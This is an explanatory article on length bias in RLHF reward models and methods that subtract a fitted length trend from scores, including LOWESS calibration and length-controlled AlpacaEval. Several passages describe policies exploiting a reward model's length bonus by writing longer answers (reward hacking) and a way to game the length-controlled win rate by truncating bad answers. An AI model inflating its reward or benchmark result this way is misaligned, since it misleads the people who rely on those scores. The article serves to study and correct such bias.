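# Removing length dependence from reward model scores by regression after training

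## How answer length enters a reward model's score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models train one because human judgment is slow and costly. People compare tens of thousands of answer pairs, and the reward model learns from their choices. It can then score any number of new answers, and its scores guide the later training of the language model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many reward models score longer answers higher than their quality warrants, a flaw called length bias. A language model trained on such scores learns to write long answers. One remedy leaves the reward model unchanged, estimates from a batch of scored answers how the average score changes with length, and subtracts that trend from the scores.

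### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. Developers add a linear layer that turns the model's last internal representation of the text into one number, the score. They then train the model on examples, each containing a prompt, the answer an annotator preferred, and the answer the annotator rejected. Because annotators choose between answers instead of scoring them, training requires a rule that relates scores to choices.

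The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things by paired comparison. Reward models built on it are the most common kind, according to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let y1 and y2 be two answers to the same prompt and r1 and r2 their scores. The probability that a person prefers the first is then

P(y1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

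The difference r1 − r2 is the margin. A margin of 0 means an even chance, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the annotators' actual choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

L = −E[ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) ],

where E stands for the average over all comparisons. A pair in which the chosen answer already leads by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to the loss. A pair that the model has confidently the wrong way round contributes a lot.

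These formulas use only the margin between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to a trained reward model's score for every answer to one prompt, and subtracting 3 from its score for every answer to another, therefore changes neither the margins nor the loss. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this shift as a term C that depends only on the prompt and that the training loss does not constrain. More comparisons of the same kind do not constrain it either, since each is between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state formally that comparisons identify the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. So a score of 4 for an answer about cooking and a score of 2 for an answer about contract law do not show which answer is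 better.

### Three uses of the score

The simplest use of a reward model's scores is ranking. The higher-scoring of two answers to the same prompt ranks first. To rank language models, an evaluator has each one answer the same prompts and compares the scores.

In best-of-n selection, the language model (called the policy in this setting) writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the answer with the highest score is kept. This filters the policy's output without changing the policy.

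The third use is training, and there are two common routes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model's scores mark one as better and another as worse, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning works from the number itself. The policy writes an answer, receives the score as its reward, and shifts toward answers that score well, at a price for drifting away from the model it started as. The quantity to maximize is

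E[ r(q, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here q is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions over answers are, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are two widely used algorithms for maximizing this objective. At the optimum, the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | q) · exp(r(q, y) / β).

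All of these uses compare answers to the same prompt, so the undetermined constant C cancels, but a length bonus does not, because two answers to one prompt usually differ in length. In best-of-n selection, the bonus favors the longer answer when scores are otherwise close. In reinforcement learning, an answer's probability grows exponentially with the bonus. If two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but only one gets a bonus of 0.2, then with β = 0.1 the optimal policy makes that answer about seven times as probable as the other.

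### Length in the annotators' choices

The bonus comes from the labels. Annotation guidelines typically ask for the more informative answer, and informative answers tend to be longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) lists ordinary cases where the longer answer should win, such as when it gives a thorough explanation with evidence and the other is vague, or when the user asked for detail. The paper leaves open whether the correlation between length and human preference should be zero. But Wang and colleagues also describe raters who favor longer answers because they look more detailed or more strictly formatted, even though they are no better.

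The preference for longer answers varies in strength between datasets. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that annotators leaned toward the longer answer when the gap in length was moderate and toward the shorter one when the gap was very large, though neither tendency was pronounced. Language models now often replace human annotators, and they seem to favor longer answers more strongly. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and ten of the twelve picked the longer answer more often than the people did.

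An experiment with lawyers shows how hard it is to separate good reasons for preferring longer answers from bad ones. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal work products at three intended levels of quality, and practicing attorneys compared them. The better version was nearly always longer too. In a follow-up, the researchers had the weaker version rewritten to be longer than the excellent one, and twelve of the same attorneys judged 300 such pairs. They chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite. Assuming that the swap reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, about two thirds of the excellent version's original advantage over a coin flip was associated with length. The uncertainty around that share is wide, and Yang and colleagues do not call all of it bias, since the longer rewrites may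 have contained more useful analysis.

### From a mild skew to a strong shortcut

A reward model trained on such choices could in principle learn what makes the better long answers better, but length is much easier to learn. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed this clearly in *A Long Way to Go*. Their 7-billion-parameter Llama models are now dated, but later work on length bias still starts from the study. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long answers to open questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with dialogues for which a language model was instructed to write better and worse versions. They then trained policies on the resulting scores with PPO.

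| Measure (Singhal and colleagues) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation of score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain from PPO that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
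| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In WebGPT (the first two rows), always choosing the longer answer would have matched the annotators only slightly more than half the time, yet the scores of the reward model trained on those labels had a correlation of 0.72 with length among eight answers to the same prompt. Because this correlation is measured within prompts, differences between prompts cannot explain it. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in the course of training and found that the reward model never became confident on most pairs. Where it did, the longer answer was largely the one annotators preferred, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher against the label. The model seems to have learned mostly from a small set of easy examples that favored longer answers.

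Balancing the data by length did not reliably remove the correlation between length and score. On WebGPT it did, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

For the third row of the table, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or piece of a word) and compared scores before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, about 2% of the overall gain. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the policy writing longer answers, as the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. The 2% figure is uncertain because, after such a large shift, few bands contain answers from both models. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the within-band share was 15.1%, still a small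 part of the gain.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward model with a formula, 1 − |length / L − 1|, which is highest when an answer hits a target length L. On WebGPT, L was 156 tokens. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as those trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may also favor long answers, but length alone does not quite explain the wins. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. They suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, which pushed the policy toward more descriptive writing. The result still counts against the learned reward models, because on this test they added almost nothing to a formula that ignores content.

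A reward model's scores can rise with answer length even when the chosen answers in its training data are shorter on average. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (December 2025), Li, Cheng and colleagues trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the Skywork preference data. In that dataset, prompt and answer together average about 623 tokens for chosen answers and 707 for rejected ones. The model's scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes variations in answer style. Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself makes reward models prone to learning simple patterns like this.

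The numbers don't fully support that reading. A few very long rejected answers can raise the average length of rejected answers even if the longer answer wins most pairs. The 0.533 correlation also appears to pool answers to many prompts, so it could partly reflect the arbitrary constants C if prompts that call for long answers happen to have high values of C. Some of the correlation may even be justified, where the longer answers are better. Still, the figure shows that a training set with shorter chosen answers is not enough to make the association disappear. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found length-related bias in all five reward models it tested, but the direction varied, and several of the newer models gave long answers lower scores.

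### Splitting the score in two

If length adds something to the score that quality does not account for, the natural step is to write the score as a sum. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, whose method is the main one of its kind, assume

r(x) = quality(x) + b(length),

where x is a prompt together with an answer, quality(x) is the score the answer should have had, and b is a bonus or deduction that depends on the answer's length and on nothing else. For two answers to the same prompt, the margin then splits as well:

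r(x1) − r(x2) = [quality(x1) − quality(x2)] + [b(length 1) − b(length 2)].

The second bracket can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking. If the shorter answer is better by 0.4 but the longer one gets an extra 0.6 for its length, the reward model scores the worse answer higher by 0.2. If b were known, subtracting it from each score would restore the right order. The assumption allows b to be nonlinear but requires it to be the same for every prompt, so 300 extra words add the same bonus in a reply to a yes-or-no question as in an essay.

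Other researchers use a similar split while training the reward model. Some train separate outputs for quality and length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, train the reward model on new pairs they generate, some with similar content but different lengths and others with different content but similar lengths. These methods require new data or a new training run, and access to the model's weights.

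Huang and colleagues' post-hoc method adjusts scores the reward model has already produced, with no new labels or retraining. It uses only a batch of answers, their lengths and their scores to estimate b by local regression (LOWESS), then subtracts the estimate from each score to get the calibrated score. A fixed length penalty also adjusts finished scores, but someone chooses its size in advance, commonly 0.001 points per character. At that size, it subtracts one point for every extra thousand characters, whether length raises the reward model's scores, lowers them or has no effect.

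## Fitting the trend of score against length and subtracting it

Huang and colleagues measure length in characters and count only the answer, not the prompt. From the lengths and raw scores in a batch, an estimator works out the length trend t, which is the average score at each answer length. The calibrated score is then

calibrated score = r − γ · t(length),

where r is the raw score and γ, the calibration strength, sets how much of the trend comes off. At γ = 0 the score stays as it was, and at γ = 1 the whole trend goes. For two answers to the same prompt, the calibrated margin is

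(r1 − r2) − γ · [t(length 1) − t(length 2)],

and its sign decides which answer ranks first.

Suppose answer A has 2,000 characters and a score of 2.5, while answer B has 500 characters and a score of 1.6. The raw margin is 0.9 in favor of A. Suppose also that the trend is 2.2 at 2,000 characters and 1.0 at 500, a difference of 1.2. With γ = 1, A's calibrated score is 0.3 and B's is 0.6. The preference flips to B, by a margin of 0.3, because B exceeds the typical score for its length by more than A does. With γ = 0.5, the correction reduces A's raw margin by only 0.6, so A stays ahead by 0.3. The preference flips once γ exceeds 0.75, which is the raw margin divided by the difference in trend (0.9 / 1.2).

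Only the difference between two trend values enters the margin, so an estimator has to get the trend's shape right but can get its overall level wrong without harm.

Huang and colleagues added γ for sets of prompts where length and quality are related, for example because every prompt asks for a concise answer. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. A slight preference for short answers therefore helps there, and the best average result over 33 reward models came at γ = 1.4 instead of 1. The average gain over the raw scores rose only from 2.93 points to 3.14, while the largest loss for any single reward model grew from about one point to about three. Huang and colleagues could find that optimum only because RewardBench has labels. Without labels, someone has to choose γ from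 what they know about the prompts, because the lengths and scores in a batch contain no independent information about quality.

### A straight line

The simplest estimator fits a straight line to the points by least squares. Its slope k is the covariance of length and score divided by the variance of length, and the calibrated score at full strength is r − k · length. The formula omits the line's intercept because it cancels in every margin.

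A fixed length penalty has the same form, but k is set in advance instead of being estimated. Huang and colleagues plotted two reward models for which a penalty of 0.001 points per character was the wrong size. Eurus-RM-7b gives scores that run to hundreds of points in either direction, so the penalty was far too small to have any effect, and the rank correlation between score and length stayed at 0.31. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had almost no length dependence to begin with (−0.04), and the same penalty pushed the correlation down to −0.30. A fitted slope would be large for the first model and close to zero for the second.

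*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a version of the straight-line correction when evaluating trained policies. For each prompt, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores and token lengths of answers from the reference policy (the model before training). It uses these to normalize the trained policy's score and length for that prompt, so that a length of +1 means one standard deviation longer than the reference policy's mean. It then regresses normalized score on normalized length over the whole evaluation set, which gives one slope for that trained policy. It subtracts the slope times the normalized length from each normalized score and converts the result back to the original scale.

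Normalizing by prompt subtracts the prompt's mean before the regression. This removes the arbitrary constant C, so prompts with both long answers and high values of C cannot bias the slope. However, each prompt needs several reference answers. The slope can also be unreliable when a trained policy's answers are all about equally long relative to the reference, because the regression needs variation in length to estimate it.

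Subtracting a straight line doesn't fully remove a curved trend, and the trends in Huang and colleagues' plots of ten reward models are curved. Suppose a reward model adds nothing for answers of 500 characters, one point for answers of 1,500, and one point for answers of 2,500, and the batch has equally many of each. Least squares gives a slope of half a point per thousand characters. Subtracting that line reduces the correlation between score and length to zero, but the 1,500-character answers still score half a point more than the others solely because of their length. A policy trained on those scores would drift toward 1,500 characters.

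Least squares is also sensitive to a few extreme points. A very long answer has a large effect on the slope because its length is far from the average. If ten answers in a batch are very long because they repeat one paragraph, and the reward model rightly gives them very low scores, they can flatten the line fitted to the whole batch.

### Averages over length bins

Sorting the answers into length bins and averaging the scores in each bin lets the trend take any shape, not just a straight line, though it changes in steps from one bin to the next. The calibrated score is the raw score minus the mean score of the answer's bin. Cleveland (1979), in *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*, traces the idea to a 1941 book by Ezekiel, who grouped points by their horizontal position and plotted the group means.

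Subtracting each bin's mean score makes the correction jump at bin edges. With bins 500 characters wide, answers of 990 and 1,010 characters fall into different bins. If the mean rises by 0.4 from one bin to the next, the longer answer loses 0.4 points more than the shorter one for only 20 extra characters. Answers of 1,010 and 1,490 characters share a bin and get the same correction, so whatever the reward model added for the extra 480 characters stays in the difference between their scores. Narrower bins reduce this remaining length effect but hold fewer answers, so their means are noisier. The noise affects long answers first because they are usually rare. An answer that is alone in its bin gets a calibrated score of exactly zero, however good or bad it is.

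A variant also divides by the standard deviation of the scores in the bin:

z = (r − mean of bin) / (standard deviation of bin).

Dividing each score's distance from its bin's mean by the bin's standard deviation makes the scores equally spread out at every length. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 among long answers and 0.5 among short ones. A long answer one point above its bin's mean then gets 0.5, while a short answer half a point above its bin's mean gets 1. This is right only if the wider spread among long answers is a flaw of the reward model. It may not be, since long answers have more room to be very good or very bad. If a score is the sum of quality and a length bonus, there is no reason to divide. Dividing also changes the differences between scores, so they no longer translate into preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model. Small bins are an even bigger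 problem than when only the mean is subtracted, because the answers in a bin of two get +1 and −1 whether their raw scores differ by three points or by a hundredth of a point. There appears to be no published test of bin-wise standardization on reward model scores.

### A moving average

The simpler of the two estimators in Huang and colleagues, called RC-Mean (RC for reward calibration), does away with fixed edges by giving each answer a window of its own. The trend at an answer's length is the average score of all answers whose length is within d characters of it:

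t(length) = average of r over answers with |their length − length| < d.

The window has to be narrow enough that the trend hardly changes inside it and wide enough to contain a decent number of answers. Huang and colleagues set d to a quarter of the average difference in length between the two answers of a pair, a rule they say they chose by intuition. In the preprint, they use the whole average difference, which makes the window four times as wide, so anyone reproducing the numbers should check which rule the code follows.

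RC-Mean does not calibrate a pair when fewer than ten answers fall inside a window. This keeps one or two odd answers from setting the trend, but very long answers, which have few neighbors, often keep their entire length bonus. When a prompt has more than two answers, the rule can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose A scores 2.0, B scores 1.5, and C, a very long answer with few neighbors, scores 1.7. If calibration puts B ahead of A but leaves every pair with C unchanged, then B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B.

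A plain average of the neighbors' scores is also skewed wherever answers are unevenly distributed in length around the target. Suppose scores rise with length. Among the longest answers, most neighbors are shorter than the target, so their average is too low and the subtraction removes too little. The subtraction removes too much among the shortest answers, where most neighbors are longer.

The method can fail badly. Huang and colleagues also tried it on 46 models trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models because the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the starting model's works as a score. For one of them, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, the moving average cut the RewardBench score from 71.5 to 49.9. With LOWESS, the largest drop for any of the 46 models was 3.7 points. Huang and colleagues do not explain the moving average's large drop, but they note that these models'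 scores are noisier.

### LOWESS

Cleveland developed LOWESS to draw a smooth curve through a scatterplot without first choosing a formula. Huang and colleagues call their version RC-LWR, where LWR stands for locally weighted regression. RC-LWR fits a local line instead of taking the local average, then reduces the influence of outliers. For a batch of n answers, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a fraction f, called the bandwidth. For a target answer, find the f · n answers closest to it in length, and let h be the distance to the farthest of them.
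2. Give each of these neighbors a tricube weight, w = (1 − (distance / h)³)³. A neighbor of the same length has weight 1, one at half the distance h has weight 0.67, and one at nine tenths of h has only 0.02.
3. Fit a straight line of score against length to the neighbors by weighted least squares. The height of the line at the target's length is the first estimate of the trend there.
4. Repeat this for every answer in the batch, and compute each residual e, the raw score minus the estimated trend.
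5. Find s, the median of the absolute residuals. Give each answer a bisquare weight, δ = (1 − (e / 6s)²)², and set δ to zero if the residual is larger than 6s in either direction.
6. Refit all the local lines with the product w · δ in place of w. Compute new residuals and weights and refit again, for a preset number of rounds.
7. Subtract the final trend from the raw scores.

The bisquare weights fall gradually as residuals grow. An answer whose residual equals the median has a weight of 0.95, and one at three times the median still has 0.56. At six times the median, an answer no longer counts in the fit. It still gets a calibrated score, so a very bad text scores low without pulling down the trend for texts of similar length. Cleveland shows the effect on measurements of 30 rubber specimens, where a single outlier visibly bends the curve from steps 1 to 4 but barely changes the final curve.

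Fitting local lines instead of local averages fixes most of the skew at the ends. If the scores rise steadily with length, the local line rises too, and its height at the longest answer is about right even though all the neighboring answers are shorter. Cleveland recommends lines over local averages because people usually make scatterplots of quantities they expect to be related.

Sparse data cause a different problem here. The neighborhood always contains the same number of answers, so it covers a wider range of lengths where answers are rare. The trend at 6,000 characters may then be a straight line extended mostly from answers of 3,000 characters. This keeps the estimate steady, but it will miss a change in the trend if the reward model's scores stop rising, or begin to fall, beyond 5,000 characters.

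The outlier weights also make the curve follow the scores of typical answers rather than the exact average at each length. If a tenth of the long answers fail and get very low scores, the plain average falls, but LOWESS may give the failures little weight and stay near the scores of the other answers. This is probably an advantage for calibration, because the low scores of failed answers reflect their quality.

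LOWESS removes nearly all of the correlation between score and length. Over the 33 reward models that Huang and colleagues tested on RewardBench, the absolute rank correlation averaged 0.29 for the raw scores, 0.21 after the fixed length penalty, 0.04 after the moving average and 0.02 after LOWESS. These correlations pool the answers to all the prompts, so some dependence may remain among answers to the same prompt. The correction is also roughly proportionate, since LOWESS reversed few preferences for reward models with little length dependence and many for those with a lot of it. The rank correlation between strength of dependence and share of reversed pairs was 0.84 for LOWESS and 0.68 for the moving average.

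Huang and colleagues also report a combination that applies the fixed penalty first and LOWESS second. It produces their headline result on RewardBench, an average gain of 3.11 points, compared with 2.93 for LOWESS alone. As they describe the combination, though, the penalty should make no difference. Subtracting a straight line from the scores lowers every local line that LOWESS fits by exactly that amount, so the residuals, outlier weights and calibrated scores don't change. The gap must come from some detail of the implementation, and 2.93 is the safer figure for the method.

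*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a more flexible curve of score against length, using a small neural network of about 6,400 parameters. But that network is part of training a new reward model, and each estimate needs large batches, which the paper gathers across eight processors. By Cleveland's approximation, 2(1 + 1/f), a LOWESS curve is about as flexible as a regression with four parameters at f = 0.9 and eight at f = 1/3.

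### Bandwidth, cost and the number of answers

Cleveland advises making f as large as possible without distorting the pattern in the data. He suggests values between 0.2 and 0.8, starting with 0.5, and finds two rounds of reweighting enough in almost all cases. When the curve is more than a visual aid, as in calibration, he recommends choosing f by cross-validation, which means predicting each point from the others and keeping the f with the smallest errors. Huang and colleagues instead chose f based on batch size and used the same value for every reward model.

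They used f = 0.9 for their smallest batch, the 5,970 answers in RewardBench, because it has few answers at some lengths. Each local line is therefore fitted to about 5,400 answers. They used f = 1/3 for two larger batches, one of about 150,000 answers from 184 language models and the other of about 300,000 answers, five for each of about 60,000 prompts. All three fits use three rounds of reweighting.

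Huang and colleagues used the Python library statsmodels, whose documentation gives a default of f = 2/3. They report the default as 1/3, which appears only in the documentation's examples. Anyone who follows the paper using the default settings will therefore get neighborhoods with twice as many answers as the paper reports. The default of three rounds matches the paper.

The difference probably matters little, because the average gain on RewardBench stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points when Huang and colleagues varied f from 0.1 to 1.0. Results for individual reward models ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 10.1 at f = 0.1, but only from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.0 at f = 0.9, so a wide neighborhood is the more cautious choice.

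The average is nearly the same at f = 1.0, where the curve can bend only gently, as at f = 0.1, where it can follow much finer detail, which also raises doubt about how much the flexibility helps. Huang and colleagues did not test a fitted straight line, so their results can't show how much of the gain comes from the curve and how much from estimating a slope. On RewardBench, at least, the slope may account for most of the gain.

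The regression takes far less time than scoring 300,000 answers with a reward model of several billion parameters. Huang and colleagues report 30 seconds on a single CPU for that many answers, and less than a minute in their conference slides. Many answers in a batch of that size have the same length in whole characters, and Cleveland notes that points with the same horizontal position share one fitted value. This reduces the work below his general estimate of order f · n², which would be 30 billion operations per round here. For large batches, statsmodels can also fit a line only at intervals and interpolate in between. With the interval it suggests, one hundredth of the range of lengths, a round needs on the order of a hundred fits.

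Huang and colleagues tested how many answers the method needs by calibrating random subsets of RewardBench separately and measuring how much accuracy improved within each. They repeated this ten times at each subset size.

| Share of RewardBench | Answers (approximate) | Gain in accuracy, LOWESS | Gain in accuracy, moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 1.31 | −0.10 |
| 5% | 300 | 2.42 | 0.34 |
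| 10% | 600 | 2.28 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 2.40 | 1.52 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 2.35 | 1.71 |

LOWESS reaches its full benefit with about 300 answers, which makes sense for a curve about as flexible as one with four parameters. The moving average needs over a thousand to get near its best, probably in part because it requires at least ten answers per window. In a batch of 60, most windows contain fewer than that, so most pairs stay unchanged.

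A practical limit of this test is that Huang and colleagues fitted the trend to each subset and judged it on the same answers. The results show that 300 answers are enough to calibrate those same 300, but the test did not measure how well the curve would work on answers from another policy or to other prompts.

Reusing a curve is technically easy. *Source code for statsmodels.nonparametric.smoothers_lowess*, by Jordan-Squire, Vogel and Perktold, lets the user pass in a list of new lengths. The program calculates the outlier weights on the original batch, then fits one more local line at each new length. The trend value for a new answer is based on neighbors on both sides if its length is within the range of the batch, but is an extrapolation if the answer is longer than anything in the batch.

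### Judges that compare two answers

Some judges never give an answer a score of its own. A language model such as GPT-4 reads two answers side by side, and its output yields a probability p that the first is better. There is then no score to plot against length, so Huang and colleagues work with the margin instead. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives

margin = log( p / (1 − p) ).

They then use LOWESS to fit these margins against the difference in length between the two answers, and subtract the fitted value. Applying σ to the result turns it back into a probability. Suppose the judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better, which is a margin of 1.39. If that answer is 600 characters longer and the fitted margin at that difference is 0.90, the calibrated margin is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 62%.

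Huang and colleagues tried subtracting the length trend on the original version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each language model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. The benchmark ranks models by win rate, which is the average probability over all prompts that GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to the baseline's.

The pairwise version makes a stronger assumption than the version for single scores. It treats 300 extra characters the same whether the other answer has 200 characters or 3,000, because only the difference enters the regression. With separate scores, the fitted trend can rise steeply at first and then level off, so the correction for those 300 characters can be larger when the answers are short. A smaller problem is that the margin is infinite when the judge is completely certain (p = 1), so the probabilities must be capped before fitting.

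The subtraction can also remove more than the effect of length. If most of the models in the comparison are weaker than the baseline, the average margin is negative even where the two answers are equally long, and the fitted curve includes that deficit. Subtracting the whole curve removes the deficit too. This hardly affects the ranking of the models, since all of them get the same shift at a given difference in length, but a calibrated win rate of 50% no longer means that a model is as good as the baseline.

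## Correcting against reference answers or a reference dataset

Each margin in AlpacaEval measures a model's answer against the baseline model's answer to the same prompt. The same arrangement works with a reward model that scores answers one at a time. For each prompt q, someone picks a reference answer y0, for instance one that the policy wrote before training, and the reward model scores it too. The difference in score and the difference in length are then

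D = r(q, y) − r(q, y0)

Δ = length(y) − length(y0).

A straight line or LOWESS curve g, fitted to D against Δ, estimates the usual margin for a given difference in length. The residual, D − g(Δ), is the part of the margin that length does not explain. The correction then adds back g(0), the usual margin at equal length, so that an answer with a corrected margin of 0 is as good as the reference by the reward model's standards.

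### Why subtracting the reference score is not enough

Suppose the raw score has three parts, the answer's quality, a length bonus b and the arbitrary constant C for the prompt:

r(q, y) = quality(q, y) + b(length of y) + C(q).

The reference answer has the same C, so it cancels in the difference:

D = [quality(q, y) − quality(q, y0)] + [b(length of y) − b(length of y0)].

Subtracting a reference answer's score from a new answer's score cancels the length bonus only if the two answers are equally long. It doesn't change which of two new answers ranks first, because the same reference score is subtracted from both. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that it also leaves the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged. In their experiments, subtracting a reference value alone brought no improvement over the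 raw scores.

The subtraction helps estimate the length effect. For example, a reward model with no length bonus might score answers to two prompts, one about cooking with C = 0 and one about contract law with C = 3. The cooking answers have 500 and 700 characters, the legal answers have 2,000 and 2,200, and all four are equally good for their prompts. A line through the four raw scores rises by about two points per thousand characters, so the correction would take 0.4 points off the longer answer to each prompt, even though the model has no length bonus. If the shorter answer to each prompt is the reference, every D is zero, so the slope is also zero.

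If g is a straight line, the reference's length cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the reference affects only the estimate of the slope. If g is curved, the reference's length also affects the comparison. Suppose g rises steeply up to a difference of 1,000 characters and is flat after that. With a reference of 500 characters, answers of 1,500 and 2,500 characters get the same correction. With a reference of 2,000 characters, the same answers are 500 characters shorter and 500 characters longer than the reference, where g is steep, so they get very different corrections.

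The reference's quality can also distort the fit. A long reference lowers Δ, and if it is long because it is thorough, it lowers D as well. The regression then counts some of that thoroughness as an effect of length. Averaging the scores and lengths of several reference answers per prompt reduces this distortion.

Several training methods subtract a reference score without the regression. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample answers from the model before reinforcement learning, then subtract the mean score of those answers from the reward for the same prompt, with no term for length. In an evaluation that combined GPT-4 with human annotators, the resulting policies' win rate against ordinary PPO exceeded their loss rate by 6 to 28 percentage points, depending on the dataset. This is consistent with the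 algebra because real PPO runs are noisy and stop short of the optimum, and a reward that varies less between prompts can make them more stable.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use σ(D), the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference, as the reward. This reward flattens out as D grows, so a policy gains little from raising an already high score. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and measured its answers on AlpacaEval. With raw scores, the answers became more than twice as long as before training and almost never beat the starting model's. With σ(D), they were 34% longer and won 71% of the time after length control. Using σ(D) limits how much reward a policy can gain from length, but the longer of two equally good answers still gets the higher reward.

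### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known length correction against a fixed reference is the length-controlled win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know how often a model would beat the baseline if their answers were equally long. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with three terms:

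P(model's answer preferred) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γ_x ).

- θ is how much better or worse the model is than the baseline overall.
- φ is the strength of the length effect for this model, Δ the difference in length and s the standard deviation of Δ. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first.
- γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly the model's results depend on it.

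They estimate the difficulties γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard together, and then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. That way, a new model's arrival doesn't change the older models' results. The length-controlled win rate is the average over all instructions of the same prediction with the length term set to zero:

win rate = 100 · average of σ( θ + ψ · γ_x ).

Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is 0.2, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 58%. Without the length term it is 43%.

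Dubois and colleagues checked the result against Chatbot Arena, where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value was 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Simpler corrections came close, with a correlation of 0.95 from averaging the separate win rates for longer and shorter answers, and 0.96 from dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference.

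They also instructed models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible.

| Model (Dubois and colleagues) | Concise: raw → length-controlled win rate | Standard: raw → length-controlled | Detailed: raw → length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
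| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The standard deviation across the three instructions, relative to the mean, fell from about 25% to 10%. For Mixtral, the correction removed nearly all of the instruction's effect. For the older GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and the relative standard deviation fell mainly because the average win rate rose. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

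A model's developer could exploit the regression by cutting off the model's bad answers after a few characters. Losses then correlate with short answers, so the regression attributes them to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They now penalize large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model first and to length second. The penalty lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate.

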